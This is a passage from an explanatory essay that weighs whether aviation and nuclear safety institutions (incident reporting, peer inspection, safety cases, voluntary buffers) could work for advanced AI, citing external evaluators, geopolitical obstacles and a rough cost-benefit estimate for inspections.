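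### How far the comparison holds

| Institution | Conditions that helped elsewhere | Advanced AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Frequent near misses, protection for people who report, independent investigators | Apparently many near misses, some protection for employees, no investigator like the NTSB |
| Peer inspection | Shared losses, inspectors who see every plant, a regulator that can close one | Evaluators inside two companies, chosen by those companies |
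| Safety cases | Fairly stable designs, a regulator that must accept the case | Claims that developers can test repeatedly, but no outside acceptance and fast-changing models |
| Buffers | Rules that bind every competitor, losses that companies can pay | Voluntary pauses and staged releases |

Critics of the comparison can point out that the missing conditions are the hardest to create. Governments see AI as a source of national power. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because China might overtake the United States, while China warned against "fearmongering". Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law, told the paper that nobody disputes that aircraft need to be safe, but there is little agreement on how much to prioritize safety in AI.

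AI changes quickly, so lessons go out of date sooner, and commercial secrecy keeps them from spreading. For example, Anthropic withholds the design of its models from the evaluator METR, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be both impossible to recover from and too unclear to learn from.

Supporters can reply that the failures seen so far were ordinary. At OpenAI, information failed to move between teams, and at Anthropic, people had configured tests badly. Inspectors and investigators have dealt with such problems for decades, and they can do so without understanding everything inside a model. Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that AI systems are less novel than many researchers assume, since risk arises from people, incentives and organisations in every industry. But their argument is about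 present systems, and they reject discussion of catastrophes from hypothetical future ones, for which the comparison with other industries is weakest.

Rival states can sometimes reach agreements too. Tan notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. AI companies and national regulators don't have to wait for a global treaty, since aircraft crossed borders for decades under national laws and smaller agreements before governments created ICAO.

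There is a strong case for trying inspections even if they are unlikely to work. Suppose an AI disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and inspections cost $400 million a year. With a 22% chance of working, inspections would be worth the money if success meant cutting the risk by about a fifth. A much smaller reduction would be enough if the harm were irreversible.

This calculation assumes that inspections do no harm when they fail. But governments might put off binding rules because evaluators are already in place, much as the Nimrod's safety case may have reassured officials. Evaluators can reduce this danger by publishing what they were not allowed to see. METR has said it will do so in its report on Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to do so as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.
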